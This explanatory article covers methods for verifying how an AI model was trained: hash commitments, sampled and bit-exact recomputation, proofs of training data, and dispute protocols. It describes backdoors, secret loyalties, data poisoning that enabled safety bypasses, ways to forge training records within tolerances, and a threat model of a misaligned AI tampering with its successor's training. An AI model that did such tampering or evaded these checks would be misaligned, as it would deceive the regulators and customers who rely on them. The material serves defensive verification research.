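# Checking how an AI model was made without trusting the software that made it

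## The stages of making a model and what an independent check is

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, which a program computes from an enormous body of text, images or other data. A fault or a deliberate change at any stage of this process can affect the weights, and reading the weights reveals very little about what the model will do. So anyone who wants to know whether a model is what its maker claims has to look at how it was made. But most records of that process come from the same software whose trustworthiness is in question.

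The prover, usually the developer, is the party that claims to have made a model in a certain way. The verifier, perhaps a customer or a regulator, checks that claim.

### From raw data to a served model

A developer starts by collecting and preparing data. Crawlers collect web pages, other programs remove spam and duplicates, and a tokenizer splits the remaining text into the short units on which the model trains. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an outside supplier can change its cleaning rules without a new version number appearing downstream. The dataset then changes even though the developer's own code has not.

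The training code and the libraries it depends on come next. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code in a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, which is too much for anyone to read. A compiler translates the code into instructions for processors, so the chips run a translation of the text a reviewer might have read. Most of the chips are GPUs, which do many multiplications at once. A large job is spread over many chips, and a network adds up their partial results.

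Training is a loop. The program takes a batch of data, has the model predict it, measures the error (the loss), works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves the weights slightly that way. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's working state.

Developers rarely release the model that this first long phase produces. They fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples and human preferences, then convert it for use, often by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model costs less to run. Finally, a serving system loads the file, puts the operator's standing instructions in front of each question and routes users' requests. A routing rule alone can send those requests to a different model, even if the approved file is unchanged.

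Each stage produces something that a verifier could in principle compare with something else. In the table, a hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and a training transcript is the record of data order, code, random seeds and checkpoints that someone could use to redo the training steps.

| Stage | What it puts out | What a check could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Dataset, tokenizer, log of the filters | Hash of the declared dataset; a second run of the filters on the same raw files |
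| Training code and libraries | Source code, list of library versions | The published version of each package |
| Compilation | Executable programs | A second build from the same source on another machine |
| Chips and network | Partial results that the chips exchange | Sums whose correct value follows from arithmetic |
| Training steps | Checkpoints, loss values | Recomputation from the training transcript |
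| Fine-tuning | A new checkpoint, or a small add-on to the old one | Hash of the parent checkpoint, then recomputation |
| Conversion | A smaller or reformatted file | A second conversion of the same checkpoint |
| Serving | Answers to users | Hash of the approved weights; the same prompts on a reference server |

The rows differ a lot in how hard they are to check. Format conversion typically gives identical output from identical input, so a verifier can repeat it and compare hashes. Training usually does not, because GPUs schedule their work in varying order and rounding errors depend on that order. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible, which is truer of current practice than of the arithmetic itself. Their advice to check the repeatable stages by hash and save the harder methods for training is sensible either way.

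*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Amazon uses to check its training runs. Across three training frameworks and five models, the system found 61 problems. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning the run continued and the loss fell but the outcome was wrong. To check an export, the system trains for one step with the learning rate at zero, so that no weight should change, and then requires the exported file to match the original checkpoint bit for bit. To check loading, it first fills every weight with an invalid value, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. None of the system's reference values come from the code under test. However, the system is designed to find mistakes, and a prover who wanted to deceive could run these tests on one job and then present the model from another.

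### How a model goes bad, and who might want it to

Corruption can enter a model through its design. In 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety rules. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), cites this as a real-world attack. By the report's account, DeepSeek's training could have run without a malfunction, because the plan itself included the malicious text.

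Malicious code can enter when software is built. In early 2026, attackers got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many models, and published a release that stole users' credentials. Cesarano and Monperrus stress that such a release can carry valid signatures, because the legitimate build system produced it.

A model can also change while it is in use. They also recall that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, with no public changelog and no way for customers to go back to the older version. Even if there was no malice, customers were in the same position as if their supplier had secretly swapped in a worse model.

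Banerjee and Aarne say an AI system has integrity when it is "free from secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, through backdoors, to secret loyalties. Evaluators can find a political slant by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A model has a secret loyalty when it secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into openly available models, and that these loyalties evade tests that look only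 at a model's answers.

As for who would do it, Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of actor:

- States, which they consider the likeliest, since states have money, undisclosed software flaws to exploit, and a record of attacks on nuclear and industrial systems.
- Insiders, whom they rate moderately likely. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business.
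- A misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals have come apart from its developer's. One that helps with coding or research at an AI company might tamper with the training of its successor. They placed this threat in the near future.
- Terrorist groups, moderately likely to try and less likely to succeed, with crude poisoning of public data as their main route.

They leave out ordinary criminals, because ransomware pays better.

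The insiders and the AI matter more to a verifier than their place on that list suggests, because either may control the systems that write the logs. If the chief executive is the attacker, the prover is the attacker, and a log that the company keeps on its own servers is about as reliable as the company's word.

### Hashes, hash trees and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier who has recorded the 64-character hash of a terabyte of weights can therefore recognise those weights later and detect a change to even one bit.

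Suppose a developer has saved four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, and hashes them to get a, b, c and d. The developer then hashes a and b together to get p, c and d together to get q, and p and q together to get r. This structure is called a hash tree, or Merkle tree, and r is its root. On Monday the developer publishes r. On Friday the verifier asks for checkpoint C, and the developer sends C along with d and p. The verifier hashes C to get c, hashes c and d together to get q, then hashes p and q together and checks whether the result is r. If the developer has changed C since Monday, the result won't match. The verifier doesn't need to see A, B or D, and with a million checkpoints the developer would need to send only twenty hashes with the file.

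Publishing r is a commitment, because nobody can then alter the data unnoticed before revealing it. This works only if the verifier picks C at random after Monday and r is kept somewhere the developer cannot edit. A developer who knew the choice in advance could prepare C honestly and fake the rest. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems that record the root in a distributed ledger; a printed newspaper would also work. If the committed value is easy to guess, such as a random seed below 1,000, outsiders could hash all the candidates to find it, so the prover mixes in a long random string and reveals it at the end. *SciCheck* (2026) applies the tree to training. It records one root for the checkpoints of each pass through the data and keeps only the segments that the verifier later draws for checking, so storage never has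 to hold more than one pass.

What a commitment cannot do is make Monday's data true. If C was a forgery on Monday, it will match perfectly on Friday.

### Three claims that people run together

A hash can show only that a file is unaltered. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cyber agencies of eight countries, cautions that a hash verifies data only against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication. Each fine-tune or quantization also makes a new file, which *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes needs a new measurement and a new signature.

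Claiming that a file came from a particular process goes much further than claiming that its hash and signature are valid. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker inside a legitimate training cluster who produces a checkpoint with a backdoor, which the cluster signs as usual. The hash and signature are correct, but the stated procedure did not produce the file. To catch this, a verifier needs evidence about the computation.

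Neither hashes nor a complete training transcript can show that a model is harmless. If DeepSeek had trained R1 on poisoned text, it could still have published correct hashes and an accurate, complete transcript of that training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow" without credible claims about the data. A vendor's signed checkpoint is likewise not evidence that the model is safe. Proof of origin still helps with checking for harm, since investigators can use it to identify which data and code to examine.

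### What a paper ballot does

Election officials faced a version of this problem twenty years ago. A touch-screen voting machine that keeps only electronic records gives an auditor nothing to compare them with. Officials expected one such system to hold 10,000 votes, but it had room for only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and part of the election had to be rerun. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a standard that such machines fail. Under this standard, a voting system is software-independent if a hidden fault in its software, whether accidental or deliberate, can never alter the result in a way that nobody could discover. It is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without a new election.

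The definition permits faulty software, provided that people can see the fault without examining the code. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, offers a thought experiment in which you can secretly replace any software in the system with your own. If you could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

Paper ballots pass this test. The voter marks the ballot by hand, or reads a printed one before casting it, so the record does not depend on trusting the machine. The scanner cannot change the ballot afterwards, and people can count the ballots without a computer. Auditing a random sample is enough, because the test only requires detection with sufficiently high probability. The popular alternatives are weaker. Confirming that a machine runs the certified software does not show that the software is correct,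 and test votes on election day fail against malicious code that can detect when it is being tested. Testing a model with a backdoor has the same weakness.

For a trained model, the closest counterpart to the ballot is probably a committed training transcript together with a verifier who recomputes parts of it on other machines, though the analogy is imperfect. If the prover's software altered a step, recomputing that step will produce a checkpoint that differs from the recorded one. The strong form also has a counterpart, since the developer can resume from the last good checkpoint instead of starting over.

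Nobody can recompute a training step by hand, so the verifier needs software too. A draft federal requirement would have accepted two electronic records if different vendors had built the systems that stored them. Rivest and Wack recommended removing it because both records still depended on software. By their standard, a verifier who recomputes a training step no longer depends on the prover's software but still depends on other software. How much this helps depends on what the two sides share. Wen and colleagues run their reference for a training step on ordinary processors, separately from the GPU code being tested, but acknowledge that the check can't detect a bug in model code that both sides use. A check's trusted base is everything that must be honest and correct for its result to be valid. A hand count of paper has a small trusted base, but the trusted base for checking a model will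 include at least some chips and some code.

The transcript also comes from the prover, whereas a ballot comes from the voter, so something has to tie the transcript to the run that really took place. The voters' marks define the correct result of an election, but the only correct weights are those that the declared data and code produce. Rivest excluded from his notion a screen that shows one candidate's name slightly brighter than the others, because it influences the voter before there is any vote to record. A slanted dataset falls outside the notion for much the same reason.

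Six approaches try to supply the missing independent record, or to manage without one. A verifier can recompute a sample of the training steps and accept small numerical differences. If the order of every operation is controlled, the verifier can instead require the recomputed steps to match bit for bit, so cheating can't be passed off as a small numerical difference. Hardware can sign a statement about which software it loaded (attestation), but the verifier must then trust the hardware and its maker. The prover can supply a mathematical proof that the computation was correct, but this takes much more computing. Inspectors can monitor the data centre from outside, for example through its power use and network traffic, and check whether the activity fits the declared run. The verifier can also test the finished model for hidden behaviour, without checking its history.

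## Recomputing sampled training steps within a tolerance

A regulator that repeated every training run in full would need as much computing power as all the developers it oversees combined. Repeating a small random sample takes far less and works nearly as well against many kinds of cheating. The developer keeps its usual chips and software and only has to save records, many of which it already saves in case a run crashes. The verifier later repeats a few short stretches of the run on other machines. If the developer has invented a tenth of the record, 29 random checks will detect this about 95% of the time, however long the run was. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a run, including the architecture, the settings and the data, because the verifier works from the whole training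 transcript.

A recomputed training step rarely matches the original exactly, so the verifier has to accept a near match. Most of the difficulty with this approach is in deciding how close the match must be.

### Proof-of-Learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to address model theft more than regulation. If two companies claim the same model, the one that trained it should be able to produce a record of the training, while a thief has only the final weights. The same record would let an owner distribute training to untrusted workers and check their results.

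During training, the prover saves its weights every k steps. It also records which data went into each step, a hash of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. It then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so nobody else can copy it and claim to have been first. The verifier then does the following:

1. Check where the run began. New weights should look like random draws from the stated distribution. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own.
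2. Measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, and pick the largest moves in each pass through the data.
3. For each pick, load the earlier checkpoint, compare the recorded data with its hash, and train for k steps.
4. Measure the distance d between the recomputed weights W′ and the recorded weights W, and accept the stretch if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance.

The verifier favours large moves to catch spliced records, which may contain only one false step among thousands. In the researchers' experiments, a pass had 390 steps, so one random check per pass would have found the splice about once in 390 tries. Checking the largest move caught it because the splice was far larger than any genuine move. The researchers conceded that a forger who knew how many moves the verifier would pick could prepare for this, and they suggested adding some random checks.

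Tests of the method used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes through 50,000 small pictures. All distances were divided by the distance between two models trained separately from different starting points, so 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated. Repeating a single step of the ResNet-20 run gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order gave 0.955, so two honest runs ended up almost as far apart as two unrelated models. This happens because the rounding noise in each step carries over into the next. Switching on the software's deterministic settings reduced the whole-run error to 0.569 but lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings made no difference for ResNet-50.

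So the verifier has to check short stretches of training and needs a threshold above the largest error an honest run produces and well below 1. Jia and colleagues found that saving checkpoints once per pass through the data, which is common practice, still left enough room for such a threshold. But each pass then has only one stretch, so checking the largest stretch in every pass means repeating the entire run. Checking with less computation requires more frequent checkpoints, which take up more storage.

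They claimed that forging a training record takes at least as much computation as honest training. A forger with only the final weights would have to reconstruct a plausible path back to a random start, and each step backwards takes at least as much computation as a step forwards. They tried this for 50 steps on small networks. The resulting records reproduced less well than honest ones, and the starting weights failed the randomness test. They could not prove the general claim and offered it as a conjecture.

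Later papers showed how to forge such proofs with little computation, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a version that withstands attack as an open problem. The tolerance, δ, is a large part of the reason. It is usually set above the honest error and far below the distance between unrelated models, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes, and a forger can use the whole range between the honest error and δ. A distance also reduces all the weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints can pass the same test, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. If δ is ten times the honest error and the model has a million weights, the region that passes has 10^1,000,000 times the volume of the region that honest noise could reach. Because the verifier restarts each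 stretch from the prover's own checkpoint, small deviations that each pass the test can also add up over the run.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) offers a partial answer by giving conditions under which no second set of data could have produced the weights seen at a given step. A verifier can check these conditions quickly on real checkpoints, and every checkpoint sampled in the experiments met them. However, the guarantee seems to cover only data that would reproduce the recorded weights exactly, so it may not rule out different data that produces weights within the tolerance.

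### Proof-of-Training-Data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder question of which data produced a given set of weights. It calls a protocol that answers this question a Proof-of-Training-Data. Making forgery expensive isn't enough, because a developer with forbidden data to hide may be happy to pay for the extra computing. The paper adds two defences to the earlier method.

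One takes away the prover's freedom to choose its randomness. Before training, the prover hashes every data point, joins the hashes to a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, r is the prover's number and ∘ concatenates strings. The seed s determines the starting weights, the order of the data and which points the prover must hold out of training. Changing one bit of one document changes all three. The prover has to fix the documents before it can know which weights they will update, so it cannot tailor the documents to push the weights in a chosen direction. The dataset has to exist before training begins, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the data comes from the model's own attempts.

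The other defence uses the model's memory of its training data. Just after training on a document, a model predicts it somewhat better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues compute a memory score by subtracting the loss on the document from the average loss on held-out text. If the held-out text has an average loss of 3.20 and the document has a loss of 3.05, the score is 0.15. If the prover claims to have used a document between checkpoints 6 and 7, its score should jump at checkpoint 7 and then fade. The verifier can test this on a small sample of documents without doing any training.

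The same scores give an upper limit on how much data the prover skipped. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should fall in the range of the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. If only 2% of all the claimed documents fall in that range, the prover skipped at most about 20% of them. Because this is only an upper limit, a high value is a reason to retrain the segment rather than proof of cheating.

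The main experiment used the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model was trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. On average, each segment's memory score peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it. Using 1% of the data, the test could distinguish honest segments from ones in which as little as 5% had been skipped. Invented checkpoints did not show this peak at all.

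The second experiment used Pythia, a family of models whose developer, EleutherAI, had published the checkpoints and the exact data order. The pattern appeared at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights and became clearer with size. It weakened towards the end of training in the smallest model but remained clear in the largest. These models are tiny by current standards, but the trend is encouraging for larger ones. *Fresh in memory* (2025) provides related evidence from fine-tuning. It reports that language models' internal activations carry a trace of when they learned something, and that the trace survives long further training on shuffled data.

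The memory tests are a screening step that adds 1.3% to the computation of the original run. They take four measurements, each on 1% of the data: the claimed documents at two checkpoints, and held-out points and other training documents at one checkpoint each. Measuring a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same data, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. This excludes retraining, which is still the final check. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so retraining just one adds another 5.6%, and the full protocol calls for retraining several random segments as well as any that look suspicious.

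Memory tests also cannot find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to look for. Adding 50% more web text to a segment left the memory scores unchanged. However, both this and adding 5% code from GitHub made the weights move noticeably further, which a verifier could spot. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that both tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that the method cannot yet find inserted backdoors.

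### What has replaced them

Neither protocol should now be used as published, but later work retains the core of both. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes checking treaty compliance by re-running training between randomly sampled neighbouring checkpoints, and adds the random starting weights, random data order and memory tests of Proof-of-Training-Data. The prover would still have to disclose its data, weights and code to someone. For treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running the training in a data centre that both sides trust.

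Newer systems keep fuller records. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which covers outsourced fine-tuning of language models, defines a checkpoint as everything needed to resume the run. That includes the two running averages that AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps for every weight it trains, as well as the state of the random-number generator, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. If any of this is missing, the repeated steps can diverge from the original ones even when the starting weights look plausible. The two averages alone roughly triple the storage needed for the trained weights.

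*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares gradients, the directions in which the data would push the weights next, instead of the weights. The verifier repeats a stretch of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch at both its own final weights and the prover's. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks them against a separate limit at each of about two dozen percentiles. This makes it harder to hide a large change to a few weights among millions of small ones than it would be with a single overall distance. The limits come from honest runs repeated on ten GPU models, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

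None of the attacks that Su and colleagues tried on their system succeeded, including one designed to stay within the limits, while Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data each failed in at least one setting. The system added 14.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting the initial calibration. In one of the language-model tests, the prover could save checkpoints as rarely as every 2,000 steps, which cut storage almost 2,000-fold. These results are encouraging, but Su and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, and Proof-of-Learning also looked secure until other people attacked it. The study also excluded attacks on the training algorithm's running averages and tested adapting existing models rather than training from scratch.

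*TAO* (2025) sets a tolerance for each operation in a network, using measured differences and known bounds on rounding error, and narrows any dispute to a single operation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the need for a tolerance by making the training steps repeat exactly.

### How many steps to check

Suppose a share f of the steps is false and the verifier picks steps at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all q checks miss with probability (1 − f)^q, and the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − f)^q. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks find at least one of them about 95% of the time. For a given f, the length of the run doesn't affect this probability. But if the prover needs only a fixed number of false steps, f is smaller in a longer run, and the verifier needs more checks to have the same chance of detection.

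| False steps in a run of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | about 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 10 | about 26,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

With 1,000 checks, the chance of finding a single false step in this run is 1%.

The experiments in *SciCheck*, on models of at most 500,000 weights, roughly match the formula. The verifier drew 10 stretches of 50 steps. When the prover had invented 10% of a run, at most 35% of such runs should have passed according to the formula, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. When the prover had invented half of a run, none passed. A single altered stretch would have had a 1.5% to 12% chance of being drawn.

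The formula also holds only if the draw stays secret until the prover has committed to the whole run. *SciCheck* reveals draws after each pass through the data, so a prover who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. Checking each stretch independently with a small fixed probability would prevent this. Each stretch must also begin where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the delivered model. Otherwise the prover could submit the record of one run and the model from another.

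The formula also assumes that every false step fails when the verifier checks it. In one *SciCheck* run, the verifier sampled a stretch of 50 steps, of which the prover had computed 35 and invented the other 15. The error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, so the run passed. If a false step fails only with probability p, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − fp)^q. With f at 1% and p at one half, 300 checks detect the forgery 78% of the time instead of 95%. If a forger can make p zero, no number of checks will help. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) states a similar conclusion in its title, but for chains of AI tasks rather than training.

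Tightening the tolerance has a drawback too, because more honest steps fail the check. With their tightest limits, Su and colleagues wrongly rejected up to 0.43% of honest steps. At that rate, if these errors were independent, an honest prover facing 300 checks would fail at least one 73% of the time. For actual use, they made the limits three times as wide. A single failed check should therefore probably lead to a closer look rather than a verdict, at least until the verifier has repeated that stretch of training several times.

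Randomly checking a small sample of steps will probably catch large-scale cheating, using a small fraction of the compute used for training, provided that the false steps fall outside the tolerance. A cheater has to falsify a substantial part of the record to hide that a contractor skipped half the work, claim safety training that never took place, invent a history for a stolen model, or conceal a large body of forbidden data spread across the run.

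Sampled checks are poorly suited to catching a backdoor, since a small number of poisoned documents can be enough to plant one and the prover might confine them to a few steps. Fines don't solve this problem. Su and colleagues have the provider put down a deposit that it loses if a check fails, and they calculate how large the deposit must be to make cheating unprofitable. With a 1% chance of detection and their allowance of 0.5% for false alarms, it would have to be nearly 200 times what the backdoor is worth to the provider, less the provider's fee. A much smaller deposit might deter a contractor from cutting corners, but a hostile state probably wouldn't care about losing its deposit.

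## Recomputing training steps bit for bit

To replay a training step exactly, the verifier loads the recorded state from the start of the step, runs the step on a different machine, and compares a hash of the result with the hash the prover committed to. The step fails the check if even one bit differs, so a forger has no error tolerance to exploit.

If a developer adds one undeclared document to a batch of a thousand, it may change the weights by less than ordinary rounding noise, and a verifier who allows for that noise will miss it. But the document will almost certainly change at least one bit among several billion numbers, which changes the hash. Spreading a larger change over many steps doesn't hide it, because even a tiny change in a single step will almost certainly alter the hash.

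Exact replay also helps honest developers. An honest step will occasionally fall outside even a carefully set tolerance, but it passes an exact replay every time. A mismatch therefore always means that something went wrong, although the cause could be a faulty chip rather than a dishonest developer. Since everyone who replays the step correctly gets the same answer, a verifier who finds a fault can demonstrate it to a court, or to a treaty partner who trusts neither side.

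To catch a false step, the verifier still has to replay that step, and a random sample will usually miss a single false step in a long run, whether or not the check tolerates small differences. The more basic difficulty is that training steps don't normally produce exactly the same result when rerun.

### Why the same step gives different bits

Computers usually store weights and gradients as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit one holds about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so a processor that adds 1 to 100 million has to round the answer back to 100 million. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the operations:

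(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

A machine that gets 0 and one that gets 1 have both followed the rules of the arithmetic. Most differences in real training are in the last digit, but they grow from step to step. This is why Jia and colleagues got a result so far from the original when they repeated the honest run.

Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, in which a computation gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. An auditor with different chips needs bitwise reproducibility, meaning the same bits on different kinds of hardware. *OPEN-1B*, a technical report from the company Gensyn, describes the obstacles to achieving this.

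The order of addition is the biggest obstacle to reproducing a training step bit for bit. A matrix multiplication consists of many long sums, and a GPU splits each sum among many threads before combining the results. A different GPU model splits the sums differently, and a CPU may add the numbers from one end to the other.

Chips also differ in how they compute a × b + c. Some round once, at the end, and others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 if the chip rounds once. If it rounds twice, the product 1.0201 becomes 1.02 and the answer is 0. Computing with a single rounding is called a fused multiply-add, and the compiler determines when a program uses it.

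Processors also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are nonzero numbers closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. Averages can differ too. Ordinary processors divide by the number of items, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by the reciprocal, and the answers can differ in the last digit unless the number of items is a power of two.

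Random numbers cause much larger differences, and two runs diverge as soon as they draw different ones. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, but each kind of chip comes with its own generator, so the same seed produces different numbers on different hardware. On an NVIDIA GPU, the sequence can also depend on how the program divided the work among the GPU's threads.

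On a cluster, the result also depends on the number of GPUs and how they are arranged. Ordinary data loaders divide documents according to the number of GPUs, so a run on 40 GPUs groups them differently from a run on 48. Each GPU then computes a gradient on its share of the batch, and the cluster adds these gradients in an order that depends on its layout. When Gensyn added the same partial gradients on a single device, the sum differed from the one produced by NVIDIA's communication library by about one part in 100 billion, which is enough to change the hash.

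A developer can disclose everything and still leave outsiders unable to rebuild the model. Hatta (2026) makes this point in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* about the most open class in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. A release in that class contains all 17 components on the framework's list, including the raw data and intermediate checkpoints, but someone who retrains the model from them may still get different weights.

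### Telling the auditor which way to round

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets GPUs add numbers in different orders and removes the effects afterwards. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs should appear only in the extra digits, which the rounding discards.

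Rounding usually removes the tiny differences between the trainer's and auditor's results, but it can sometimes make them larger. For example, if both round to whole numbers and the trainer's GPU computes 2.4999 while the auditor's computes 2.5001, the trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded. Here the log records "down", so the auditor also rounds to 2.

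But the auditor can't always round in the direction the trainer did. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor gets 1.9999. If the auditor also rounds down, it gets 1. So the trainer logs a direction only when its value is close enough to the halfway point, and logs "ignore" otherwise. Choosing that threshold requires an upper limit on how much two GPUs' results for the same operation can differ, which Srivastava and colleagues estimated from experiments.

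They trained an image classifier with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. For every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types, the auditor ended up with exactly the trainer's weights. Rounding without the log didn't produce an exact match. With unoptimised code, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main problem is storage. The compressed GPT-2 log took 18 to 20 MB per step, and each step covered only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the text, training even this tiny model on 400 billion tokens would produce around 14 million gigabytes of rounding decisions. Almost all of that data would go unused, because the auditor needed only about 20 corrections per step out of tens of millions of logged values. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to predict which values will be needed.

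The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little influence. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can work out where the two machines disagree and choose the rounding in those places. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because every choice still comes from the right data and settings and changes a value by only one unit in its last digit. They leave a full analysis to later work. Twenty such choices per step would add up to two million over a run of 100,000 steps, so that analysis is probably worth doing before relying on the method against a capable adversary.

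### Settling a dispute without repeating the run

In this scheme the auditor repeats all of the training. A judge who has to decide between trainer and auditor can't do the same, so the two parties first narrow down their disagreement. Each builds a hash tree over its checkpoints. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes for the first half of the run. If those match, the disagreement started in the second half; otherwise it started in the first. They keep halving until they find two neighbouring checkpoints where they agree on the earlier and disagree on the later. For 100,000 steps this takes about 17 halvings. The judge then needs to repeat only the training between those two checkpoints, and an auditor who made up the accusation will lose the dispute.

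*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the judge's work much further. A client gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. The referee can be the client's own modest computer, and the client gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

The dispute proceeds in two phases:

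1. Find the step. Each provider sends the hashes of up to about a hundred checkpoints spread over the run. The referee finds the first one on which they differ, and the providers repeat only the stretch before it, this time with checkpoints closer together. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds are enough for 100,000 steps. Arun and colleagues rejected halving because a hash is so short that sending a hundred at once is quicker than many rounds of messages.
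2. Find the operation. A training step is a fixed sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. For every operation, each provider hashes a description of what it did, which includes hashes of the inputs and outputs. The referee looks for the first entry on which the two lists differ.

At that point the referee usually knows enough to decide. If one provider has the wrong operation in that place, the referee can see this from the model's specification. If the providers disagree about an input, the referee can tell whose is genuine from an earlier hash that both accepted. The referee has to recompute the operation only if they agree on the inputs and disagree on the output, and this takes roughly a hundredth of the memory and computing power of the full step. Providers can't change the operations they claim to have run between the phases, because the checkpoint hash in the first phase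 is the root of a hash tree over the operations in the second.

The providers' extra work is also small. With 100 checkpoints per round, they repeat just over 1% of the run but have to store several terabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. With 20 checkpoints, they repeat a little over 5% and store a few hundred gigabytes.

Verde's main cost is that the client pays for all the computation at least twice. The client also needs providers who won't collude, and if all of them are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong answer. Verde makes the most sense for contract work with many independent suppliers. A regulator can't easily ask a second company to duplicate a frontier training run, but it could use the same procedure to settle a dispute over a part of the run that its own auditors had replayed.

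Verde needs exact arithmetic because two honest providers would otherwise get different results, and the referee would have to rule against one of them. Arun and colleagues therefore built RepOps, a library in which every operation adds its numbers in the same order on all hardware. A matrix multiplication has many output values, which a GPU can compute in any order or all at once. RepOps keeps that parallelism and fixes only the order of the additions within each output value. It doesn't need a rounding log or the assumption that errors stay within the extra digits.

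On an A100, a data-centre GPU, training a language model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with the standard libraries. On the older and smaller T4, it took 374% longer. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU, which differs considerably from how developers train large models.

### Open-1B

Gensyn, which employs most of the researchers behind Verde, has since extended RepOps to a cluster. In 2026 it released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps and about a month. According to *OPEN-1B*, anyone can replay any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same bits.

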